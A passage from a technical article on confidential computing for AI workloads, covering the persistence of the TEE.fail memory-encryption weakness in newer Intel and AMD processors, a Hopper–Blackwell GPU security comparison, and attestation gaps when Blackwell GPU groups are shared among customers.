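Newer processors haven't removed the weakness that TEE.fail exploits. Intel lists Xeon 6 as affected, and the AMD attack worked on Zen 5. Chuang and colleagues write in their 2026 poster that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. They expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

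Intel once used stronger memory encryption in its PC processors, but it could protect at most 512 MB. Intel changed the method so that servers could protect up to 1 TB, which a confidential VM with a large model needs. A future design would have to combine that capacity with encryption that produces different ciphertext each time the same data is written, which Chuang and colleagues describe as a problem for further research.

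NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, bring more improvement.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted, according to Meta | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Closed to the host but not encrypted | Closed to the host but not encrypted |
| Several GPUs for one guest | The guest gets the whole group | The guest can get one, two, four or eight GPUs from a shared group |

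*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) confirms that NVLink is encrypted on Blackwell. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in GPU memory, describes it as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. Meta's conflicting account of Hopper is probably more reliable, because Meta runs those GPUs and has no reason to invent a weakness in its own service. *CloakLM* also explains that GPU memory remains unencrypted because the GPU reads the weights each time it runs the model, and encryption would slow every access too much.

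Sharing a group of GPUs among customers creates a new gap in attestation. On Hopper, one guest receives all the connected GPUs, so no other customer uses the links between them. On the Blackwell B300, the host manages switches that serve several customers at once. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can verify the TDX report, the GPU's confidential mode and ready state, and the health of the links as the guest sees them. The attestation evidence doesn't yet cover the program that manages the switches, its configuration or the routing tables, so the customer can't use it to confirm that the switches connect only the GPUs assigned to the guest. Encryption should still protect the data on the links.
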